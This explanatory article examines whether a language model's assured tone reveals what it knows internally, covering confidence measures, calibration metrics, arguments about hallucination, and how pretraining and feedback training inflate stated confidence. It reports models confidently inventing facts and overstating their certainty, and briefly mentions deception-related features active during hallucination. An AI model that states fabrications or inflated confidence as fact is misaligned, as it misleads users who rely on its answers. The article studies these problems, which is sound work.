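# Whether a language model's confident tone is evidence of what it knows internally

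## What tone, stated confidence and inner knowledge mean

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently on almost any subject, but they often state false things in the same assured tone as true ones. Researchers call these fluent false statements hallucinations. In an invented example, the botanist Margaret Ellery was born on 2 May 1871, but a chatbot asked for her birth date replies, "Margaret Ellery was born on 9 June 1867," with no sign of doubt. Asked the same question about Albert Einstein, the chatbot answers with a sentence of the same form and gives the correct date, 14 March 1879.

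When a librarian gives an exact date without hesitating, people reasonably suppose that the librarian has seen it somewhere. Some readers treat chatbots the same way and take assured wording as a sign that the model knows the answer. Others, having caught a chatbot in a confident falsehood, conclude that it has no internal sense of what it doesn't know, though this is still disputed. Both groups are using the model's wording to infer something about its internal state. Whether that inference is sound depends on how the model produces the wording and on which of several different things "confidence" refers to.

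### How a model writes a sentence

A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It uses the text so far to estimate the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A separate step picks one token, usually at random weighted by these probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the computation on the longer text. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) illustrates this with the question of who directed the film *Fight Club*. The selection step may pick "David", and the model, with "David" now in its input, may then produce "Fincher".

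The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the lists, drawing in information from other positions in the text, and the model computes its probabilities from the last layer's lists. The lists, one for each layer and position, are called hidden states. A chatbot's users don't see them, but anyone who can run the model on their own machine can record them.

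Suppose a model has written "Margaret Ellery was born on". A date has to come next. The model may assign almost all the probability to one year, or spread it across forty. Either way, sampling picks one year, and the finished sentence looks the same. The text shows which year was picked, but not how likely the other years were.

### Five things called confidence

A confident tone is assertive wording without hedges, which any reader can see whether or not anyone has asked the model how sure it is. Epistemic markers are words and phrases that signal certainty or doubt. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) distinguish markers that strengthen a claim ("I am sure that") from those that hedge it ("might"). The Ellery sentence contains neither but still sounds sure because it states its claim with a plain "was". *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026)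 uses the same contrast, with "is" for certainty and "might" for doubt, and also counts "I don't know" as an expression of uncertainty. Tone is only a rough guide to certainty even among people because, as Ulmer and colleagues point out, speakers also hedge to be polite and strengthen claims to persuade, and a word like "possible" has no fixed probability.

Stated confidence is the number or category, such as "95%" or "high", that a model gives when asked how sure it is. Papers also call it verbal or verbalised confidence. A typical request, used by Kim and Kang (2026) in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asks for a best guess and the probability that it is correct. The resulting figure is generated text, not an instrument reading. The model computes probabilities for "95", "90", "70" and so on, then one is sampled at random according to those probabilities, and a second run may well produce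 another. Keeling and Street conclude that a single reported figure cannot directly indicate a degree of belief, even if the model has one. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, also raise the concern that a model could give sensible figures by imitating a person who does, without sharing that person's beliefs.

Token probability is the probability a model assigned to the tokens of its own answer, which anyone with access to the model's probabilities can look up without asking the model. Multiplying the probabilities for an answer of several tokens penalises length, so three tokens at 0.8 each come to 0.51. Kim and Kang therefore use the geometric mean, which is still 0.8 for those three tokens.

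The model assigns these probabilities to strings rather than to the claims they express. Lin and colleagues point out that if a claim has many possible wordings, each may get a low probability even though the model's outputs hardly vary on the claim itself. For example, "1871", "May 1871" and "in the spring of 1871" divide the probability among them, although all three give the same year.

High values mislead too. Suppose the Ellery sentence has eight tokens. Grammar and the question nearly force seven of them, which get a probability of 0.99 each, while the year gets 0.15. The geometric mean is still about 0.78, mostly because of predictable words such as "was born on". Even the year alone might get a high probability for a poor reason. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fluent falsehoods can be highly probable when they follow common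 patterns.

One way to avoid the problem of wording is to turn the claim into a yes-or-no question. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and read off a probability they call P(True). This helps, but Keeling and Street show how hard it is to get from such a number to confidence in a proposition. "Sure" and "absolutely" affirm the claim too, so their probabilities should be added to that of "Yes". The totals for yes and no still add up to less than 1, because some probability goes to irrelevant tokens like "triangle", so the yes total is divided by the sum of the two. This calculation leaves out "probably" and "perhaps", which also express an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious rule for combining 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably". Rewording the question also changes all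 the numbers.

Agreement across repeated answers offers another approach: put the same question many times and see whether the answers match. Counting identical strings would bring the paraphrase problem back, and semantic entropy is designed to avoid it. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) sets out the procedure in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to one question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same.
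3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers spread over them.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group answers that have the same meaning, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". In the simplest version, the entropy is minus the sum of p × ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers. If ten replies about Ellery split into five for 1867, three for 1871 and two for 1869, the entropy is about 1.03. It would be 0 if all ten replies had the same meaning and 2.30 if each had a different one.

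Grouping answers by meaning requires judgement. Software groups two answers when each entails the other. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" because the full date entails the year but the year doesn't entail the full date. This raised the entropy even though the answers didn't conflict. The spread of answers also depends on user settings such as temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling. At a temperature close to zero, almost any model will give the same answer repeatedly.

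A more basic limit is that consistent answers can still be wrong. If the training text repeated the same wrong date for Ellery, the model might give that date ten times out of ten, with an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues therefore aim their method only at arbitrary errors, which change from one run to the next.

Researchers read the last of the five from hidden states with a probe. A probe is a simple classifier or regression, separate from the model, trained to predict some property from those states. To build one, researchers run the model on a large set of questions, save the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, label each answer right or wrong, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. Then they test the formula on new questions. The probe's only input is the numbers in the hidden state. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) compares this to inferring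 from a brain scan alone whether someone believes a claim.

What a probe measures depends on the labels used to train it. The probes in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), for instance, learn to predict semantic entropy, not correctness, so a high reading means that the model's answers would vary in meaning if the question were repeated. Even a probe trained on statements labeled true or false may have learned to detect something other than truth. Its training set has to consist of settled facts, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* observes that, for such facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online.

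For the Ellery reply, the five could easily disagree. The tone could be assured and the stated confidence 95%, while the year has a probability of 0.15, the answers vary when someone repeats the question, and a probe reads "probably wrong". An inner signal of error is information in the hidden states or the probabilities that predicts an error, as the last three do here. Such a signal can be wrong, and there is no special reason to treat a token probability as the model's "real" uncertainty. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares stated confidence with token probabilities and with semantic entropy, and treats these last two as imperfect stand-ins for internal confidence. It also distinguishes agreement between two kinds of confidence from agreement with the facts, since two measures can match closely and both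 be far too high.

### Three senses of "the model knows"

"Knows" is at least as ambiguous as "confidence". *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) criticizes the field for having no clear definition of the knowledge that language models might acquire. We need to separate three senses of the word to answer the question about tone.

In one sense, a model knows when Ellery was born if it encodes the right answer, whatever it writes. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measure this knowledge by using the model to score candidate answers, pairing every correct answer with every plausible wrong one, and calculating the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. If the correct year, 1871, scores higher than 1869 and 1875 but lower than 1867, the model's knowledge of the date is 2/3 by that scoring method. Gekhman and colleagues call the score external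 if it comes from token probabilities and internal if it comes from hidden states. The two can differ, so a model may write 1867 while its hidden states rank 1871 first.

Inner knowledge can also mean that a model encodes whether its answer is likely to be right. Someone who cannot recall a phone number usually realises it before trying to dial. Similarly, a model's hidden states might contain no trace of 1871 and still differ systematically between questions it gets right and questions it gets wrong. Kadavath and colleagues use P(IK), for "I know", to mean the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly. They caution that a predictor of P(IK) may have learned only how hard questions are in general, and not what this particular model knows.

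In the most demanding sense, a model knows something only if it uses that information in what it does. A probe can find information in a hidden state even when that information has no effect on any word the model writes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes probing as giving an upper bound on the information that a model could use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criterion that a pattern of activity must carry the information and the system must use that information to perform its task.

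To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to intervene. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model runs and watch how the output changes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* gives the toy example of pushing the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain, that is evidence that it was using the representation. For Ellery, researchers would add a direction that a probe associates with wrong answers and see whether "was born on" changes to "may have been born around". If the wording stayed the same, that would count against use, although they might have picked the wrong layer. A change would show that the direction can affect the wording, but it would not quite settle whether the model normally relies on it, because a strong push can move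 hidden states to values they never reach without intervention.

The false reply about Ellery is compatible with almost any combination of these. The model might encode 1871 and still write 1867. Or it might encode nothing about the date but a lot about how unreliable its answer is, and that information might not affect its tone.

### Scoring confidence against the facts

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Suppose a model answers ten questions, states 90% confidence each time, and gets six right. Its accuracy is 60%, which is 30 percentage points below its confidence.

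Real models give a variety of figures, so researchers sort answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, take the gap in each, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

If the model gives ten more answers at 60% confidence and five are right, their gap is 0.10, and the ECE over all twenty is 0.20. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero. Because the formula takes absolute values, the ECE does not distinguish an overconfident model from an underconfident one, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out. The ECE also varies with the number of bins.

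The ECE has a more serious weakness for anyone trying to decide which answers to believe. If the model with six right answers out of ten states 60% confidence every time, its confidence equals its accuracy and the ECE is zero, but a user can't use those scores to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) describes any constant score equal to a model's average accuracy as perfectly calibrated "but barely informative".

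AUROC measures something the ECE misses, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For example, six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. If all ten answers have the same score, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. If every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, the AUROC is 1.

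| Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.39 | 1 |

The bottom row shows the opposite failing. The figures are much too high for the wrong answers, but they separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly, so a user who noticed the pattern could trust the 95s and check the 90s. (The 0.39 assumes that the 95s and the 90s fall in separate bins; a single bin for all ten answers would give 0.33.) Kadavath and colleagues accordingly describe AUROC as "indifferent to calibration".

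AUROC only requires ranking answers by confidence, so it applies to any of the five kinds of confidence, including tone if someone first ranks the wordings from hedged to assured. A model that states every answer as flatly as the one about Margaret Ellery has an AUROC of 0.5 for tone, even if a probe on its hidden states could perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

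## The argument from confident falsehoods to ignorance

Assured wording tempts readers into two different arguments. The argument from assurance goes like this:

1. The model answered in an assured tone.
2. Speakers who sound sure usually know.
3. So the model probably knows the answer.

The argument from error starts with an answer that turned out to be wrong:

1. The model stated a falsehood in an assured tone.
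2. If it had any inner sense that it didn't know, it would have hedged or declined to answer.
3. So it had no inner sense that it didn't know.

People often treat each other's confidence as a sign of knowledge, and this usually works well enough. Anthony Cruz, host of the Psychonomic Society's podcast episode *The overconfidence of LLMs*, gives the example of two friends on a trivia team who shout different answers, where the team will probably write down the answer of whoever seems more confident. This works less well with chatbots. In Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, one of Cruz's guests, the Carnegie Mellon professor Danny Oppenheimer, explains that people have practised since birth at reading cues such as a furrowed brow or a slow reply, and that chatbots offer few of them. Users must rely on the wording instead, but Oppenheimer's coauthor Trent Cash told TribLive that models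 "always use this kind of authoritative, friendly tone". Because the tone hardly varies, users can't use it to tell good answers from bad ones.

The argument from error has appeared in print since ChatGPT's first weeks. In a 2022 article quoted by the philosopher Fisher (2024), Ethan Mollick described how readily the program would invent evidence for a dinosaur civilisation, then wrote that it "literally does not know what it doesn't know". A study by Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues found that models continued to overestimate their quiz scores after taking the quiz. Bittel's 2025 article about the study for Carnegie Mellon ran under the line "Large Language Models appear to be unaware of their own mistakes" and described one model's estimate as "demonstrating its lack of self-awareness". Simmons makes the same claim in the title *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don’t Realize It*.

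The study measured stated confidence, not tone, but the inference to "unaware" rests on the same assumption, that a system that sensed it had done badly would have reported it. Oppenheimer was more careful, telling Bittel that AI "appears not to engage in introspection, at least not skillfully". *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024), an earlier poster on the project, reported that ChatGPT was well calibrated on American football predictions, which fits poorly with a general lack of self-awareness.

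Journalists also drew the opposite conclusion from the same study. Axios' *AI is overconfident even when wrong, says report* (2025) opened with "There's a good chance AI is lying to you". A liar believes something other than what they say, so a model that was lying about its score would have to have some idea of the real one. One set of inflated estimates thus served as evidence that models are unaware of their errors and as evidence that they conceal them. (Some writers use "lie" purely as a warning. Willison (2023), in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, defended the word for its "visceral clarity" while denying that the software has any intent.)

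The argument from error is valid, but premise 2 is doubtful because it assumes that a model's inner sense of ignorance would show in its wording. The argument from assurance needs a similar link between wording and inner state. A chatbot's confident falsehood shows that a model can sound sure and be wrong. This doesn't refute premise 2, since a speaker can be sincerely mistaken, but it gives little reason to trust the model's tone as a guide to anything else.

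### The exam guesser

In March 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued against premise 2 in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He describes filling in "C" on multiple-choice tests at school when he was stumped, because a blank scored zero and a guess might score something. The same logic extends to questions where almost nobody guesses. "Thomas Edison" might be right one time in ten when the question is who invented something. "John Smith" has perhaps one chance in ten thousand of being the person who negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona, which is still better than the zero chance of a blank answer.

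Alexander imagines a student who knows nothing about the cotton gin, a machine for cleaning cotton, but writes an essay about it anyway. The student claims that Edison invented it in 1910, that it made gin the drink cheaper, and that the resulting alcoholism led to Prohibition, and cites a made-up historian in support. Students rarely do this because they would be mortified, but according to Alexander, models have no shame to stop them.

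The fake essay is the main counterexample to premise 2. Its sentences sound as confident as those of an honest essay, but the student knows they are made up. So a writer can state a falsehood confidently while knowing that they don't know the truth. This part of the argument doesn't depend on any facts about AI.

Next, Alexander argues that training turns models into writers of this kind. A model starts with random settings and guesses the next token, and training adjusts the settings towards whatever would have been right. For "I went out with my friend Mr. ___", the best possible guess is a common surname. Over trillions of tokens even wild guesses are sometimes right, and Alexander says wrong ones carry no penalty, so the best strategy is always to guess. Models therefore guess by default, and Alexander's explanation for why they ever refrain is that companies train the habit down to a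 tolerable level before release.

The argument's last step is from the claim that the model is guessing to the claim that it knows it is guessing. Alexander had meant to call the essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations", partly because researchers had reported that features related to deception are active in a model while it hallucinates. That claim about hidden states needs to be examined separately. Friends talked Alexander out of the title. Unlike a liar, who withholds a better answer, the model has no better answer than "John Smith" and offers that, "while knowing that the chance it's right is very small".

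Some of these steps are stronger than others. The student example shows that premise 2 fails for some writers, and the account of training makes it plausible that models guess. But guessing doesn't require awareness. A program that picks a surname at random from a telephone directory is guessing, and nobody would say it knows its guess is probably wrong. The word "knowing" in Alexander's conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the evidence about deception features. Without that evidence, the essay shows only that a model *may* have some sign that its guess is poor.

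That is still enough to answer the people Alexander had in mind, who treat hallucination as proof that a model is a pattern-matcher with no idea what is going on. If a student can produce the same text while aware of what they are doing, the text alone can't prove that the model is unaware.

### Sincere confabulators and false memories

Several commenters on the Astral Codex Ten essay preferred a different human comparison, "confabulation", where some patients with memory disorders fill a gap with an invented story. One quoted the memory researchers Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch, who define it as "honest lying": the patient says plainly false things without meaning to deceive anyone, and may cling to the story when shown the truth. The same commenter mentioned Michael Gazzaniga's work in the 1970s with split-brain patients, whose left hemisphere would invent reasons for actions that the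 right hemisphere had started.

If chatbots resemble these patients more than they resemble the student, the argument from error reaches the right conclusion after all. Alexander replied that an earlier draft had included a comparison with a memory disorder of this sort, but that the comparison now looked like a red herring because it was unclear how training would encourage such a disorder. That is a fair reason to find the guessing explanation more complete, but it doesn't test one explanation against the other, since the student and the patient could write the same sentence about Edison.

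A student who guesses for marks should respond differently to a change in the rules than a patient who believes his own story. The student will stop guessing if wrong answers lose marks, but the patient won't change his story. One commenter argued that models still guess when told to prefer "I don't know", and that developers would have easily eliminated the habit if models had the self-awareness Alexander describes. This is a better argument than the one from tone because it is based on what happens when the incentive changes. It isn't decisive, because training could make the habit of answering strong enough to override an instruction, as another commenter suggested. It also depends on how consistently current models ignore such instructions, and the commenters gave only their impressions.

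A commenter raised a subtler objection, accepting that something inside the model differs when it makes things up but denying that this amounts to knowing. The commenter cited two brain-imaging studies, by Roberto Cabeza and colleagues in 2001 and by Scott Slotnick and Daniel Schacter in 2004. In both, brain responses differed between true and false memories even when people judged both to be true. A volunteer might say "yes, I saw that one" about both an item they were shown and one they weren't. A researcher with a scanner can find a difference in the brain responses, but the volunteer can't use it and would be surprised to learn which memory was false.

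This considerably weakens Alexander's use of "knowing". It also weakens the argument from error, because that argument's conclusion can be read in two ways. If "no inner sense" means that nothing inside distinguishes the error from a correct answer, the volunteers are a counterexample, because their brains carried a trace of the difference even as they made sincere, confident mistakes. If it means that nothing *available to the speaker* distinguishes them, the volunteers are consistent with it. Much of the disagreement about confident falsehoods comes from switching between these readings. People say "it has no idea" in the second sense and then conclude that there is nothing inside to find.

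It is also unclear whether the knowledge would belong to the model or to the character it plays. One commenter pointed out that the model may give "Smith" a probability of 1%, so the information is in the model, but the assistant character has no idea that it is bluffing. Another distinguished the simulator, which predicts text, from the character, which talks to the user, and thought "hallucination" was a fair description of the character. Alexander suggested, with low confidence, that pretraining creates the simulator, later training creates the character, and hallucinations are the simulator's behavior showing through the character. If he is right, the model could know that a sentence is a bluff even though Claude does not.

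The most technical complaint was about Alexander's claim that wrong guesses go unpunished. In pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token rather than making one guess. The penalty is usually −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so the penalty grows as that probability shrinks.

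Suppose a training text gives a person's birth year, and the model has learned only enough to narrow it down to forty equally likely years. If the model gives each year a probability of 1/40, the penalty is ln 40, or about 3.7, whichever year appears. If it puts 90% on 1867 and divides the rest equally among the other thirty-nine years, the penalty is only 0.1 when 1867 appears, but about 6.0 in the other thirty-nine cases out of forty. The average penalty is then 5.8, much worse than the 3.7 from giving every year the same probability.

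So Alexander is wrong about this phase of training, which penalizes misplaced confidence quite heavily. But correcting this error supports the essay's conclusion, because the penalty pushes a model towards probabilities that reflect how unpredictable the next token is. A model that states "1867" without hedging may well have spread its probability over forty possible years.

But the penalty applies to wording as much as to facts. One commenter imagined a training text that reads "The cotton gin was invented by Eli Whitney in 1793". For a crude word-by-word predictor, the same sentence with "Edison" and "1910" matches that text more closely than a correct sentence that begins "A modern mechanical cotton gin was created by".

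### Whether a model can be confident, or assert anything

Researchers who say that a model knows its chance of being right is very small are crediting it with a degree of belief in a proposition, which philosophers call a credence. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who write this way generally mean it literally. Many of them want honest models and share Lin and colleagues' worry about mere imitation, which would be pointless if models had no confidence to report.

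It is hard to say whether a language model has credences, or degrees of confidence, at all. Keeling and Street set aside a model's own reports, since these could be mimicry, and think it more promising to ask whether credences would best explain what models can do. For example, a model can follow text commands such as "move left" through a simulated space and then describe the layout. It may do this by having degrees of confidence about where things are, or it may have learned statistical patterns in language that are good enough for the task.

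Probes can predict better than chance whether a statement is true, but that doesn't settle whether language models have credences, or degrees of confidence. Keeling and Street argue that a probe would succeed just as well if the model had desires about these statements and the strength of those desires happened to correlate with truth. Even a belief-like representation might only distinguish true claims from false ones, without degrees of confidence. In 2024 they concluded that credences in language models are plausible but the evidence for them is inconclusive.

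Coherence is another difficulty. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Freedman and Toni that models can't report credences that satisfy the basic axioms of probability. A model breaks those axioms if, for instance, it gives 70% to a claim and 50% to its denial. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* lists coherence as one of four conditions for belief-like representations, along with accuracy, uniformity across subjects, and use. People also fall short of this standard. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) describes an audience member objecting to the word "beliefs" for language models. The speaker replies that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent. Incoherent reports are a reason to distrust what a model says about its credences, but if they showed that it has none, the same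 might be true of most people.

The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater take a more dismissive view, which Fisher criticises. They start from Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Their "soft" version doesn't require the speaker to intend to mislead anyone about what they are doing. As Fisher reads them, having no attitude towards the truth is enough to count as indifferent to it, so a machine without attitudes qualifies.

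Fisher thinks this argument is too quick. If a model has no mental states, it may not be *saying* anything, just as the wind isn't saying "shhh" when it blows through the trees, and so it may not be bullshitting either. Fisher instead proposes that a model engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it answers a factual question with content that it hasn't assessed for truth, a definition that depends on the model's procedure rather than its attitudes. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that Fisher and other critics don't fully address the original argument on its own terms, and rejects that argument as incoherent and as having implausible implications.

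Alexander's guesser doesn't quite fit Frankfurt's definition of a bullshitter. The student who writes "Thomas Edison" wants to be right and picks Edison because he is the most likely answer, whereas Frankfurt's bullshitter pays no attention to the truth. *Worth Reading* (2026), a blog post about Alexander's essay, overlooks this difference and treats "shameless guesses" and "bullshit" as two names for one thing.

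If these positions are right and models have no credences, or no attitudes of any kind, then the chatbot had no idea that its date for Margaret Ellery was wrong, but it also had no idea that its date for Einstein was right. The conclusion follows entirely from a view about what sort of thing a model is, and the false date adds no support. Mollick's remark also rests on such a view, since the reason given is that the program is "not an entity at all" but an algorithm.

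Fisher's definition makes the matter partly an empirical question of whether a model assesses content before outputting it. Fisher says that, as far as anyone knows, an unaided model does not, and the remedies Fisher discusses mostly rely on outside sources such as search engines. A signal in the hidden states that separated likely truths from likely errors would complicate that view, at least if the model used it.

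Fisher also gives a good example of how hard it is to infer such a procedure from the output. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. Fisher knew of no such event, but ChatGPT described one, set in the summer of 1992, with onlookers laughing and photographers recording the scene. In November, ChatGPT answered the same prompt by saying there was no documented incident of the kind. It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had begun checking its answers. Fisher withdraws this suggestion in a footnote, because other users were still getting false stories from similar prompts.

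### What an assured tone is worth in numbers

Even if a model's wording doesn't always follow its inner state, its tone can still be weaker evidence of what it knows. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often the model sounds confident when it knows the answer than when it doesn't. Statisticians call the ratio of these two rates the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds that the model knows the answer by this ratio gives the odds after hearing a confident tone, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

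The numbers in this example are invented. A model faces 1,000 questions and knows the answers to 600. It sounds sure on 97% of those 600 and on 90% of the 400 it doesn't know. For simplicity, suppose it gets all 400 wrong. On 200 of these, its hidden states carry a signal of error. The signal slightly affects the wording, so the model sounds sure on 88% of the questions with the signal and 92% of the 200 without it.

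| | Questions | Assured answers | Hedged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | 600 | 582 | 18 |
| Doesn't know, inner signal of error | 200 | 176 | 24 |
| Doesn't know, no inner signal | 200 | 184 | 16 |

The first argument, from assurance, gives the user almost no evidence that the model knows the answer. Before reading an answer, a user who knows these rates should give the model a 60% chance of knowing. The model knows 582 of the 942 assured answers, so an assured tone raises that chance only to 62%. The likelihood ratio is 0.97 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.08.

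A hedge is much more informative. The model doesn't know 40 of the 58 answers that contain one, so a hedge raises the chance that the model doesn't know from 40% to 69% (a likelihood ratio of 0.10 ÷ 0.03, or about 3.3). Bittel reports similar advice from Cash, who thinks users should take a chatbot's admission of low confidence as a good sign not to trust the answer. But hedges are rare, and the model states 360 of its 400 wrong answers without one.

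A user who catches the model in a confident falsehood may want to know whether it had an inner signal. Of the 360 assured wrong answers, 184 had no such signal and 176 had one, so catching the falsehood raises the chance that there was no signal only from 50% to 51%. These numbers therefore give the argument from error very little support, with a likelihood ratio of 0.92 ÷ 0.88, or about 1.05.

Premise 2 amounts to the claim that this ratio is large. Suppose the signal nearly always affected the wording, so that the model sounded sure on only 10% of the questions where it had one. There would then be 20 confident falsehoods with a signal and 184 without. A confident falsehood would make it 90% likely that the signal was missing, and the argument from error would be a good one. It would work well enough for a careful librarian, but whether it works for a chatbot depends on how strongly training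 has tied the model's wording to its internal state, which nobody can determine from a single answer.

Collecting more confident falsehoods doesn't help much. Compare this model with another that never has an inner signal and sounds sure about 92% of what it doesn't know. In 400 wrong answers, the model with signals would sound sure in about 360 and the model without them in about 368. Chance alone would typically shift either count by five or six. Users don't know these rates in advance, but even one who did would have trouble telling which kind of model a chatbot was after catching it in hundreds of confident errors.

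None of this shows that a signal exists. In the example, 49% of the confident falsehoods have a signal behind them only because the starting assumption was that half of all wrong answers do. Starting from 5% would have given 4.8%. Alexander's student gives a reason not to start at zero, and the false memories show that a signal could exist without the speaker being able to use it. But rejecting a bad argument for ignorance leaves the odds where they were before the argument was made. It would be the same mistake in the other direction to conclude that the model knew all along because its tone doesn't prove it had no idea.

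## How training makes models sound sure

A confident tone is good evidence of knowledge only if knowledge produces it. Training can also produce the tone directly, whatever the model's hidden states contain. This could happen in several ways, since models learn from text whose writers mostly sound sure, the people who rate their answers mark down hedging, and the tests that developers compete on give no points for "I don't know".

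### Imitating assured prose

In pretraining, a model learns to continue text as its writers would have. Someone who doesn't know when a botanist was born usually leaves the date out, so sentences with "was born on" come mostly from people who had looked it up. The model learns this phrasing and can then use it to give a birth date for someone it has barely read about. Ulmer and colleagues also found that the frequency of epistemic markers, such as hedges, depended heavily on the domain of the text.

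In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model would learn to express doubt from text alone. They trained a small model, with 318 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), only on Classical Chinese, China's literary language until the early twentieth century. Nobody rated its answers or tuned it to act as an assistant, so any hedging had to come from the texts.

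To look for an inner signal, they measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average of −ln p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave each token. A perplexity of 31 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 31 equally likely ones. They wrote 92 prompts about real historical events and 92 about invented ones, such as a Tang emperor ordering a campaign against the Arab Empire. Another 92 added an invented act to a real event, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination in 1057 and presenting the art of flying. Average perplexity was 31.3 for the real events, 74.7 for the invented ones and 132.8 for the mixtures.

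The model's probabilities therefore separated real from invented history, but its wording did not. Phrases of doubt appeared at a rate of 8.3% for questions on familiar subjects and 3.5% for unfamiliar ones. Ministers in the training texts often begin "This foolish minister does not know" and then answer in confident detail, so the model had learned the phrase as part of a familiar kind of exchange. When asked what Bitcoin is, the model wrote fluently about the ritual jades of the Zhou dynasty. The gap between the two rates comes from seven snapshots of one training run, which aren't independent, and Chen and colleagues call it suggestive.

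The tests also covered seven older English and Japanese models. Five of these predicted invented history less well than real history, but none hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions. The largest, GPT-2 XL, continued "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people".

Chen and colleagues conclude that saying "I don't know" doesn't emerge from language modelling and needs explicit training. Their study shows something narrower, that a model can pick up "I do not know" as a mannerism, in which case even its hedges are weak evidence of what it knows. Perplexity here measures how unexpected the researchers' prompt was, not whether the model's own answer was wrong, so it isn't yet an inner signal of error. Some of the difference in perplexity may also come from stock phrases. "Huo Qubing marched from Longxi", part of one of the real prompts, appears 40 times in the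 training texts, while the phrase for a campaign against the Arabs never appears. GPT-2 XL did hedge more on unfamiliar questions, at 4.7% against 2.7%, but thirty questions were too few to confirm or rule out a weak link. No model in the study had more than 1.56 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

### What raters and reward models prefer

After pretraining, developers usually tune a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to score answers as the raters would, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that score highly. If raters dislike hedges, the language model will learn to drop them even when the doubt is justified.

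Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this bias at several points in the process. They asked models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families to express their certainty while answering multiple-choice questions. Versions without RLHF hedged more often than they strengthened their claims, and versions with RLHF did the reverse. They then gave an open-source reward model questions about capital cities, with replies phrased in about thirty common ways, such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedges −1.86.

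The human ratings used to train that reward model showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. So raters favoured answers with neither kind of marker, though the differences are small and the hedged texts may have been worse answers. In the same paper's user experiment, people relied on unmarked answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that claimed certainty.

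Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, avoided that difficulty by comparing two copies of the same answer, one with a random confidence score between 7 and 10 and the other with a random score between 0 and 3. Reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when raters had rejected the answer.

Leng and colleagues also asked language models for a confidence score from 0 to 10 on a test of common-sense questions. Models without preference training used a fairly wide range of scores, while preference-trained models gave scores mostly near the top. The researchers describe this training as harming calibration, but their results for one model, Llama3-8B, are mixed. When that model answered directly, without reasoning first, its calibration error (ECE) fell on four of six tests after preference training. Its accuracy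 rose on all four, and a model that always reports full confidence looks better calibrated whenever it gets more answers right. On an object-counting test, the tuned model had an accuracy of 49.1% and an ECE of 0.508, close to the 0.509 it would have had if it had reported full confidence every time. Its AUROC on that test was 0.499, so its scores were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

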